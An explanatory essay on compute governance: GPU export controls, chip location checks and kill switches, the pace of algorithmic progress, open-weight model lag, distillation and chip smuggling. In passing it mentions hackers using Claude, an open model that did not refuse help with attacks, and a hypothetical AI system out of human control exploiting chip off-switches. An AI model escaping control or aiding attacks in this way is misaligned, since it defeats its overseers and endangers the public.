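One way to compare a GPU restriction with DNA screening is by precision, the share of affected people or orders that are dangerous. The figures here are invented. Suppose a million people buy GPUs in a year, two of them plan to misuse AI, and a new rule burdens every buyer. Suppose also that DNA suppliers receive a million orders, two of which are dangerous, and that screening sends 1% of orders to a human reviewer, including both dangerous ones.

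| Invented case | Harmless buyers or orders affected | Dangerous ones affected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for all GPU buyers | 999,998 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| DNA screening | 9,998 | 2 | 0.02% |

Screening is a hundred times as precise, yet 9,998 of its 10,000 reviews concern harmless orders. Almost any check for something very rare falls mostly on harmless people. Airport security staff search millions of passengers who have no intention of attacking a plane, and most people put up with it. A GPU restriction is therefore not wrong just because nearly all GPU users are harmless.

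The burden on each person also matters. If registering a GPU took ten minutes, a million buyers would spend about 167,000 hours on it. If suppliers reviewed 10,000 of a million DNA orders, at three hours each, the reviews would take 30,000 hours. But suppliers actually flag about 5% of orders, which would raise the total to 150,000 hours, nearly as long as registering all the GPUs. Making each GPU buyer wait months for a licence would be far worse than either.

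Screening has a second advantage, which the precision figures don't measure. The reviewer can refuse an order because of its sequence, but an official who registers GPU buyers would approve both misusers unless the police already suspected them. The rule would burden a million people and might not stop either misuser, although the register could help investigators after an attack.

### What lawful users lose

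Most of the evidence on the burdens of GPU restrictions comes from export controls, because no country seems to have tried capping private ownership of GPUs. Some of the best evidence on export controls comes from people with a stake in them.

The November 2026 rule already worries institutions in Southeast Asia that want to own their chips. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore. He says those affected include research institutes, telecoms companies and national AI projects, and he expects new projects to be delayed by months. He thinks companies that rent from an American cloud provider will notice less. If so, the rule gives a research institute a reason to rent from an American company instead of buying its own machines, even if owning them would suit its work better.

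Shares in two companies that build data centres in Malaysia fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which relays reporting by The Edge Malaysia. An analyst said an earlier US chip rule had delayed the award of projects by six to seven months. The fall in share prices reflects business that investors expected the companies to lose, and part of that business would have come from the Chinese customers the rule is aimed at, so the fall probably overstates the harm to everyone else.

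In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the rule, defends its choice of countries. Chips bound for China have often passed through Southeast Asia, and Thailand hosted servers that Moonshot used to train its Kimi K3 model. He thinks Brazil fits the list least well, though he can think of reasons for concern there too. His defence is fairly convincing if the aim is to stop chips from being diverted to China, but a country can be a smuggling route even when nearly all its chip buyers are honest.

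GPU restrictions could raise or lower prices. Licences add to suppliers' costs, and buyers in a restricted country may pay a premium. But every chip that a Chinese company can't buy is available to somebody else. The January 2026 licence policy requires that sales to China not delay American orders, which suggests that officials see Chinese and American buyers as competing for the same supply. Export controls may therefore benefit buyers in unrestricted countries. A worldwide ownership limit would not favour any group of buyers in this way, except perhaps the companies that run monitored data centres.

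Critics also worry about privacy and about who ends up in control. Alec Muffett, who blogs about computer security, predicted in 2024 that legislators would soon limit how much computing power people may have at home. His *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* compares such ideas to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Sastry and colleagues, who want to govern compute, share some of his concerns. They warn that a central record of who uses large amounts of computing would attract hackers, and that companies might get regulators to serve the companies' interests. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum post that proposes strict controls, expects Nvidia to welcome onerous rules if they keep smaller competitors out.

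Narayanan and Kapoor fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would make society less safe. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. Only employees of those companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs. These dangers are serious under a regime that restricts who may build or release AI, but less so under a register of large data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls "a modest intervention", though they doubt that the controls can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

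Restrictions can also hurt American chipmakers. In *Export Controls on AI Chips*, ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, criticized a draft of the rule that would have capped GPU exports to more than 140 countries, including Israel and Singapore. It mainly objected that the caps would cost American companies sales and let foreign chipmakers take their place. It asked what officials would do if a country could import 25,000 GPUs and three American companies each applied to sell it 10,000. It also warned that the rule could damage diplomatic relations, and predicted that many countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if Washington made them choose. Nobody could test this prediction, because BIS never enforced the rule.

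ITIF still wanted some control over chips. It proposed that the government concentrate on clusters of 100,000 to 400,000 GPUs, which are few, visible and more than almost anyone can afford. Many supporters of compute governance agree with it on that point.

### The reply: leave small users alone

Sastry and colleagues answer the targeting objection by limiting what they want to govern. Their first guardrail is to exempt consumer-scale computing and non-AI chips. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover but which might also gain if the rules held back its rivals.

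As an example of a well-aimed rule, they point to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told officials to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who buy enough computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. They put the cost of that much computing at no less than 100 million dollars. At the price and chip speed in their own footnote, it would take about 94 million hours on an H100 at 5.60 dollars an hour, or roughly 520 million dollars. No student or hobbyist will ever fill in that form. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

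Further guardrails deal with the remaining costs:

- Regulators should use methods that reveal as little as possible, ideally only whether a computation complied with the rules.
- Officials should review every threshold at least once a year and loosen it if it has become too strict.
- The law should limit what regulators may ask for, and provide for public comment and internal inspectors.

This is a good answer to worries about gamers and graduate students, but it misses most individual misusers, because they are small users too. In the invented example, a rule for buyers of more than 1,000 chips might affect 200 companies but neither of the two misusers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance can't reliably control the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small but dangerous model, and that other policies will have to address that risk. Large-scale controls can still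 affect misuse indirectly, by influencing which models companies train and who can rent large amounts of computing.

The exemption may also become harder to maintain. Sastry and colleagues think people might one day train powerful models on many linked gaming GPUs, so that consumer chips could no longer be separated from AI chips. They suggest that governments may then have to rely more on other tools. MIRI proposes restricting AI research in response to much the same worry.

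### Which measures does the reply protect?

| Measure | Small lawful users | A misuser with a few GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for cloud orders of 10²⁶ operations | Exempt | Unaffected |
| November 2026 data-centre rule | Exempt; it starts at about 758 H100s for companies from listed countries | Unaffected |
| AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn | Largely exempt in most countries, up to about 1,700 H100s a year | Largely unaffected |
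| November 2026 licences for five countries | Covered, unless the buyer belongs to an American company | Possible delay for new data-centre chips |
| Eight-GPU possession limit | Nearly all individuals exempt, many university laboratories not | Unaffected up to eight |
| Remote lock on AI chips | Probably no audits, but the lock would be on their chips too | Unaffected unless regulators already suspect them |
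| Memory cap on gaming cards | Covered | Slowed down |

The reply holds fully for identity checks on huge cloud orders, which don't affect small users. It holds fairly well for the data-centre rule, although a data centre may have to find out who owns its small customers to show that its large ones are permitted.

Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need licences even for small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exemption for such orders, but Holland & Knight list it among the provisions that the November rule removed. National Law Review adds that most other licence exceptions are also unavailable for these five countries. On paper, a Brazilian university that wants four H100s was therefore better off under the Diffusion Rule than it is now.

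The Biden administration's export controls on China have also affected consumers. By February 2024, they had stopped Nvidia from freely selling the RTX 4090, a gaming card, to Chinese customers. Yet Sastry and colleagues wrote that month that the controls targeted only the most advanced data-centre chips.

The eight-GPU limit would exempt almost every household, but a typical AI server contains eight GPUs, so a university laboratory with two servers would have to accept monitoring or move them. The exemption might also shrink, because better algorithms would be a reason to lower the limit further.

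*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* describes AI chips that would stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. Such a measure could spare small users most of the paperwork and still give the regulator power over them. Regulators could probably skip audits for a company with 16 H100s, which the post describes as far less dangerous than one with 140,000, but the small company's chips would still depend on the renewals. One commenter objected that whoever issued the renewals would have a kill switch for any critical infrastructure that ran on such chips.

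Another commenter suggested an annual limit on the memory of enthusiasts' graphics cards. Because memory limits what a lone user can run, this measure comes closer than any other in the table to restricting a misuser at home. It is also the measure that could least exempt harmless people, because every buyer would get the weaker card. With an eight-gigabyte limit, the misuser could still link five cards to hold the 70-billion-parameter model, while video editors, 3D artists and many gamers would have less memory than they do now.

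## Why do supporters think computing power can be controlled?

A few GPUs are enough to misuse a model that already exists, but training a powerful new one takes thousands. Supporters of compute controls therefore concentrate on training. Sastry and colleagues set out the case in four steps:

1. The most capable general-purpose models take the most computation to train.
2. That computation needs hardware that a government can detect, withhold and count, and that very few companies make.
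3. The other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control.
4. A government that wants to control an ingredient of AI should therefore choose compute.

The evidence for the first step is developers' spending. The computation used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, while the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled every two to two and a half years, a total increase of only about 37- to 90-fold. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more on larger clusters. They did so because of "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as computation, data and model size increase.

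### The four properties

Compute is detectable if an outsider can find out that somebody has a lot of it. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. There must be more by now, but governments could still list them.

But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware from an engineer's point of view. Ansari knows of no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

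Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people also can't use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it. Export controls rely on chips being excludable, and have had mixed results. According to Ansari, Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, wrote in 2025 that most assessments find chip diversion to be fairly small. But Chinese companies have still been able to use chips outside China. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 partly on servers in Thailand.

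Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds. The computation in a training run is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed they achieve and *t* the running time. Suppose 25,000 A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, ran at 35% of that speed for 90 days. The total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use.

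Regulators rarely have these inputs unless the developer supplies them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that none of the EU, Britain or the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies designed. The most advanced foundries print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Below, the earlier figures for design, foundries and lithography come from Sastry and colleagues.

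| Step | Around 2020–2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs | Nvidia still leads, but Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design, and Huawei supplies Chinese buyers |
| Foundries | Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest | TSMC still dominates and also makes advanced chips in Arizona; China's SMIC makes chips for Huawei with older equipment |
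| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all of it | The same three lead, while China's CXMT is trying to catch up |
| EUV lithography | ASML, a Dutch company, was the only supplier | ASML is still the only commercial supplier |

Chip design has become less concentrated, but memory and lithography have changed little. Each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so the most concentrated parts of the chip industry have fewer suppliers than any of these products. That may change, as Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Ansari also cites a mathematical model in which overly strict export controls speed up the development of the rival's own chip industry.

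Concentration in the supply chain gives governments power over new chips, but not over the millions already sold. That power is also divided, since ASML answers to the Dutch government, TSMC to Taiwan's, and two of the three memory makers to South Korea's. Washington therefore needs allies that agree with it or that it can pressure.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and don't give data, algorithms or skilled people that rating on any of them. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but what happened to the encryption controls of the 1990s makes the contrast with algorithms hard to dispute.

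### Three uses, and whom they restrict

A government could use these properties for visibility, allocation or enforcement. Sastry and colleagues give examples of each and say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

| Use | Examples | Who is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports of large training runs; an international chip registry; monitoring that hides the content of the work | Nobody loses access, but owners and customers must disclose information |
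| Allocation: subsidies | Cheap computing for medical research or poorer countries; a shared international laboratory | Nobody directly, though other buyers may find chips scarcer |
| Allocation: limits | Export controls; production quotas; a government chip reserve | Chosen countries, or every buyer |
| Enforcement | Limits on linking chips; chips that need renewed permission to run; cloud companies that cut off rule-breakers | Rule-breakers, and honest users if the mechanism fails |

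The chip reserve is a far-reaching form of allocation. A government, or several together, would buy most of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or rent them out at a pace it considered safe. In one example, the reserve would fill half of every order and hold back the rest for at least six months, even for cancer researchers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the reserve would probably raise prices, and that societies rarely trust officials with the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

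Visibility is much easier to defend because it takes little away from anyone. But a registry of chips helps prevent misuse only if somebody acts on the information, by investigating a developer or refusing a sale.

### Stopping a dangerous model before it exists

Critics of chip restrictions would regulate harmful uses of AI, as is done with the products of most industries. Sastry and colleagues also expect such rules but give two reasons why they wouldn't prevent the worst harms. First, a finished model runs on so little hardware that officials can't find every copy, especially after a developer has published the weights or a thief has stolen them. Second, a single copy can do enormous damage. If it designs a new pathogen or computer virus, the design can spread far beyond the machine that produced it.

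A control on training would take effect before there was a model to copy. If nobody has trained a model that can break into a hospital's network, an attacker cannot use one. This is the supporters' best argument about misuse, because it also applies to hacking, where the attacker needs no materials that a supplier could refuse to sell.

There would also be few developers to check. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. The number has surely grown. Suppose a regulator reviewed 30 developers and three of them were about to release a dangerous model. One review in ten would concern a real danger, compared with one in 5,000 in the earlier hypothetical example of DNA screening. This comparison makes training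 controls look a little better than they should, since the three developers would not be planning any harm themselves.

The argument's most important premise is that the dangerous capability needs scarce computing power. This is plausible for the best hacking models, which come from companies with huge clusters, but much less so for specialised biology models. President Biden recognised this in his 2023 executive order, which required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences using at least 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. At the speeds assumed earlier for MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would perform that many operations in about six months. A threshold low enough to cover such models therefore also covers well-equipped university laboratories.

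The developer must also be likely to release the model's weights or lose them to theft. Otherwise the company could train the model, keep it secure and monitor how customers used it, and society would get the benefits with less of the risk. Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, do publish their weights, and theft is a real possibility for the others. But people can also misuse a model whose weights are secure. The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude as ordinary customers, so the important safeguard in that case was the developer's own monitoring.

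Finally, someone has to recognise that a model will be dangerous before it is trained. Scaling laws predict a model's average error but not specific abilities, such as finding flaws in banking software, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. A regulator would therefore usually be unable to prove that a planned model is dangerous, and stopping every large training run would also prevent many useful models from being built.

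A licence is a more practical form of control. In the approach Heim described in the 2023 interview, developers of the most advanced models might get access to supercomputers only if they followed good safety practices. The licence could require a developer to test a dangerous model and protect it from theft, though it would not stop the model from existing. Much of the protection would then come from the licence's conditions, which developers would accept to get computing power.

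#### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both use expensive equipment, which inspectors can look for, to turn a widely available input into something much more powerful. The researchers say the comparison fails when someone obtains a model's weights. That person can skip training, which is the step the control was meant to guard, while someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs the uranium.

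The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. Ansari notes that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation for each answer. A rule that counts only training computation would miss this improvement. He found almost no proposals for governing the computation done when a model is in use.

### What the hardware can do today

Proposals for compute controls often mention chips that report their location, count their own calculations or stop working unless authorized. Ansari rated the readiness of such mechanisms on a four-point scale. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's reading of published work. Chipmakers may have made more progress in private.

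| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now, including working prototypes | Cloud companies' billing records; software that recognises AI training; rough power monitoring; inspections; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks coordinated between cloud companies; chip registries; location checks by software |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters for computation; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches in chips |
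| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' approval; limits on linking chips built into the chips themselves |

Some entries in the top row are less impressive than they sound. In tests on users who were not hiding anything, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on users who were trying to hide their training.

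#### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are close to practical use, and the proposed Chip Security Act would promote them. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time *t* between question and answer sets a maximum distance *d*:

$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, because a reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

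A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because a poor connection can make a chip that hasn't been smuggled seem farther away than it is. Officials would have to treat it as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of smuggling. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key.

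Verifying where chips have gone could improve export controls, because a regulator might not need to demand a licence from every buyer in Brazil or Malaysia. It would do far less against misusers who rent computing power.

#### Counting calculations and switching chips off

The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, so they are not designed to withstand an owner who wants to falsify the count. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors apiece. Each circuit would have an allowance of computation and would shut down its part of the chip unless an authority renewed the allowance. Together they would take up at most

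$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle, though Ansari suspects that properly protected circuits would need to be larger. The bigger problem is that nobody has made such a chip and tested it against attack.

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the supply chain could become less concentrated than it is now by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Governments might therefore get the technology at about the time they lose the power to make every manufacturer install it.

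### Nvidia's objections and others

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way to control or disable a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. His main example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way for officials to listen in. Researchers found a serious flaw in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

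Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. But Reber's warning about off-switches is still convincing, and supporters of compute governance share it. Sastry and colleagues write that criminals, or even an AI system out of human control, might use a remote off-switch to disable important computers. These researchers would consider such a switch only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high.

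The objection is much weaker for location checks, which don't need to give anyone power over the chip. Reber himself accepted phone-finding features that users control. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that verifies a chip's location. Smugglers won't install it, so it is of limited use against them, but its existence makes it hard to argue that verifying location is inherently unsafe.

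Privacy is a harder problem for measures that monitor what a chip is doing. In the 2023 interview, Heim pointed out that Netflix runs its service on Amazon's computers even though Amazon has a competing streaming service. Netflix can do so because it trusts that Amazon can't see its work. Amazon does know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to notice a very large training run but not to distinguish a hacker from a small business with the same bill. Ansari expects some trade-off between privacy and reliable proof to remain, even with methods designed to protect privacy.

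Governments that import chips also object that if the United States could switch off chips abroad, it would have power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armed forces. The IAEA can inspect a member's nuclear plants, but it can't shut them down remotely. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari has found no detailed design for this.

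### What Heim and his co-authors expect from compute controls

Heim has acknowledged the limits of his approach. In the 2023 interview he called it an "open question" whether governments could stop people from gathering large amounts of compute. He complained that policymakers love hardware and assume it will work, even though computer security is generally terrible. He preferred putting controls in cloud data centres rather than in special chips, because the cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and the customer never gets a chance to tamper with the machine. He claimed only that compute controls could give people time to build defences, not that they could keep a capability from everyone forever.

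Heim and colleagues are just as cautious in their 2024 summary. They warn that intrusive controls could strengthen authoritarian governments and say that "some things are better ungoverned". They also say that suspicion of the full paper is healthy because some of its co-authors are from OpenAI.

More recently, members of the group have put more emphasis on verification, or checking that companies and countries keep their promises. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk on the technical side of AI governance, Heim (2025) spoke of systems that let people "trust math over people" in international agreements and company commitments. In 2025, Belfield proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a treaty against the spread of the most advanced chips, which is more ambitious than anything the 2024 paper endorsed. Miles Brundage, who has left OpenAI, turned to independent audits of AI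 companies. In 2026, he and his colleagues described four levels of assurance. The highest, which they say is not yet feasible, includes short-notice inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

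## How long does a GPU restriction keep a capability out of reach?

Heim and other supporters of compute controls say the controls can delay access to a capability but not prevent it permanently. Training gets cheaper every year, so people with few chips can eventually train models that once required a huge cluster. They may get access even sooner if a company with plenty of chips publishes a comparable model.

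### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model that correctly classified 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. They expect an access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. They also expect a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model, so whoever spends the most can achieve better performance than anyone has before. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already described both effects for data efficiency.

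Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. After two years, a university with an unchanged cluster could train a model that would once have taken nine times as much computation. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading company would have 25 times as much computation after two years, which the better algorithms would make equivalent to 225 times as much. The company's lead would therefore grow even though the university could do much more than before.

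For misuse, the access effect matters more, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, even if a company has a better one. The better model matters to defenders if they can use it.

### How fast the requirement falls

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, an amount that the largest runs have probably exceeded already. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* every year, the time *t* it takes to fall by a factor *F* is

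$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r}$$

| Yearly fall | Tenfold (to 10²⁵) | Hundredfold (to 10²⁴) | 500-fold (to 2 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

If the compute needed to train the capability fell a hundredfold, it would reach the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement. At the cloud price used earlier, the cost would drop from about 520 million dollars to 5.2 million. The amount of compute in the last column is roughly what 16 H100s could supply in a year of continuous training.

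The three rates come from studies that measured different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predicted text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of close to three each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. These figures cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, not the later phase that teaches it to follow instructions and reason.

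The sixfold rate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated that, with computation held constant, better methods raised the best models by 0.297 units a year. They also estimated that multiplying the computation by *e* (about 2.718) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods was therefore worth a factor of

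$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The second estimate is shaky because it comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The yearly fall could be by a factor of 1 to 50, depending on the generation.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that level, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates include gains from the later phase of training and from copying stronger models. Their weighted average is about a 60-fold reduction per year, and their median is 16-fold.

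The estimate of 60 times a year is the least reliable of the three. The results for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a commenter on the full post took this spread as a sign that the method didn't work. The author replied that leaving out two suspect models lowered the average only to 44 and didn't change the median. He expected a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter forecast a fall of about 13 times for one capability level, so they disagreed more about the method than about how large the fall would be.

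*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a hundredfold fall takes two years. It would take 6.6 years at the low end of the interval and 1.2 years at the high end, a wide range for anyone deciding whether the time gained is worth the burden.

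Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help mainly in large training runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied. However, an H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than half a minute, so the lower figure is weak evidence about a group that trains on several chips for months. Leading companies also keep many of their improvements secret, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and smaller developers get those late or have to rediscover them.

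Cheaper hardware, by contrast, shortens the delay. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling about every two years, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would cut the cost of training by a factor of 100 in 3.2 years, instead of the 4.2 years it would take with algorithmic gains alone. A chip restriction can deny better hardware to the people it covers, but it can't stop them from reading about a better algorithm, which is why MIRI also wants limits on research.

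### Publication is faster than cheaper training

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a developer publishes the weights, a limit on training no longer keeps that model from anyone with those few GPUs.

Nobody can reliably undo the release of a model's weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, but couldn't prove that nobody had made another copy. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, even for a model that never left its developer, because training leaves copies on many machines.

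Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had scored an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability since January. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The four-to-seven-month lag for hacking mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown.

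The real gap may be wider than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares results on public tests with results on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap they measure as four months would be nearly eight. Some of the difference may come from companies that host open models badly.

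A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart also found a large gap. They gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but did far worse than the leading American models. It also did not refuse to help with attacks. An attacker who downloads such a model gets a weaker tool than the best closed one, but no company can monitor their use of it or cut off their access.

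Most misusers can therefore expect to wait months for a capability, not the years shown in the table. A GPU restriction can lengthen the wait only if it slows the companies that train and publish models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the US export controls could reduce misuse by private individuals in any country, even though the US government adopted them for other reasons.

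### Distillation

A developer that is behind can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's stronger model, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a developer without a stronger model to learn from would have to wait about a year and a half for the same 33-fold reduction in computation.

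A developer in another country can distill a model by training on its answers, without access to its weights or its developer's chips. OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it didn't publish the evidence.

Distillation requires a strong teacher model to copy, though. If every country limited training, there would be fewer teachers and distillation would slow down too, but if only China's developers face a limit, American companies will keep producing them. Distillation may also work poorly for skills that the teacher's developer tries to suppress. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws.

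### Chips that reach Chinese developers anyway

Estimates of smuggling are rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would be a modest number, but 140,000 would be enough for several training runs on the scale of GPT-4's if the buyers could bring the chips together.

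The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times sets out what the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed:

- Commerce began to investigate in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025.
- Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.
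- American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, who used to run the company.
- The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and by mid-November 2026 neither department had announced such a finding. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports. It has since hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns*.

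HeadTopics also reports that Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to nearly $3 billion. If Megaspeed had spent all of that on H100s at $30,000 each, it would have owned about 100,000. That is the most the company could have diverted at that point, not an estimate of what it did divert.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his personal relationships, including one with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* relays a report that US intelligence suspects her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. His resignation doesn't show how many chips, if any, reached China.

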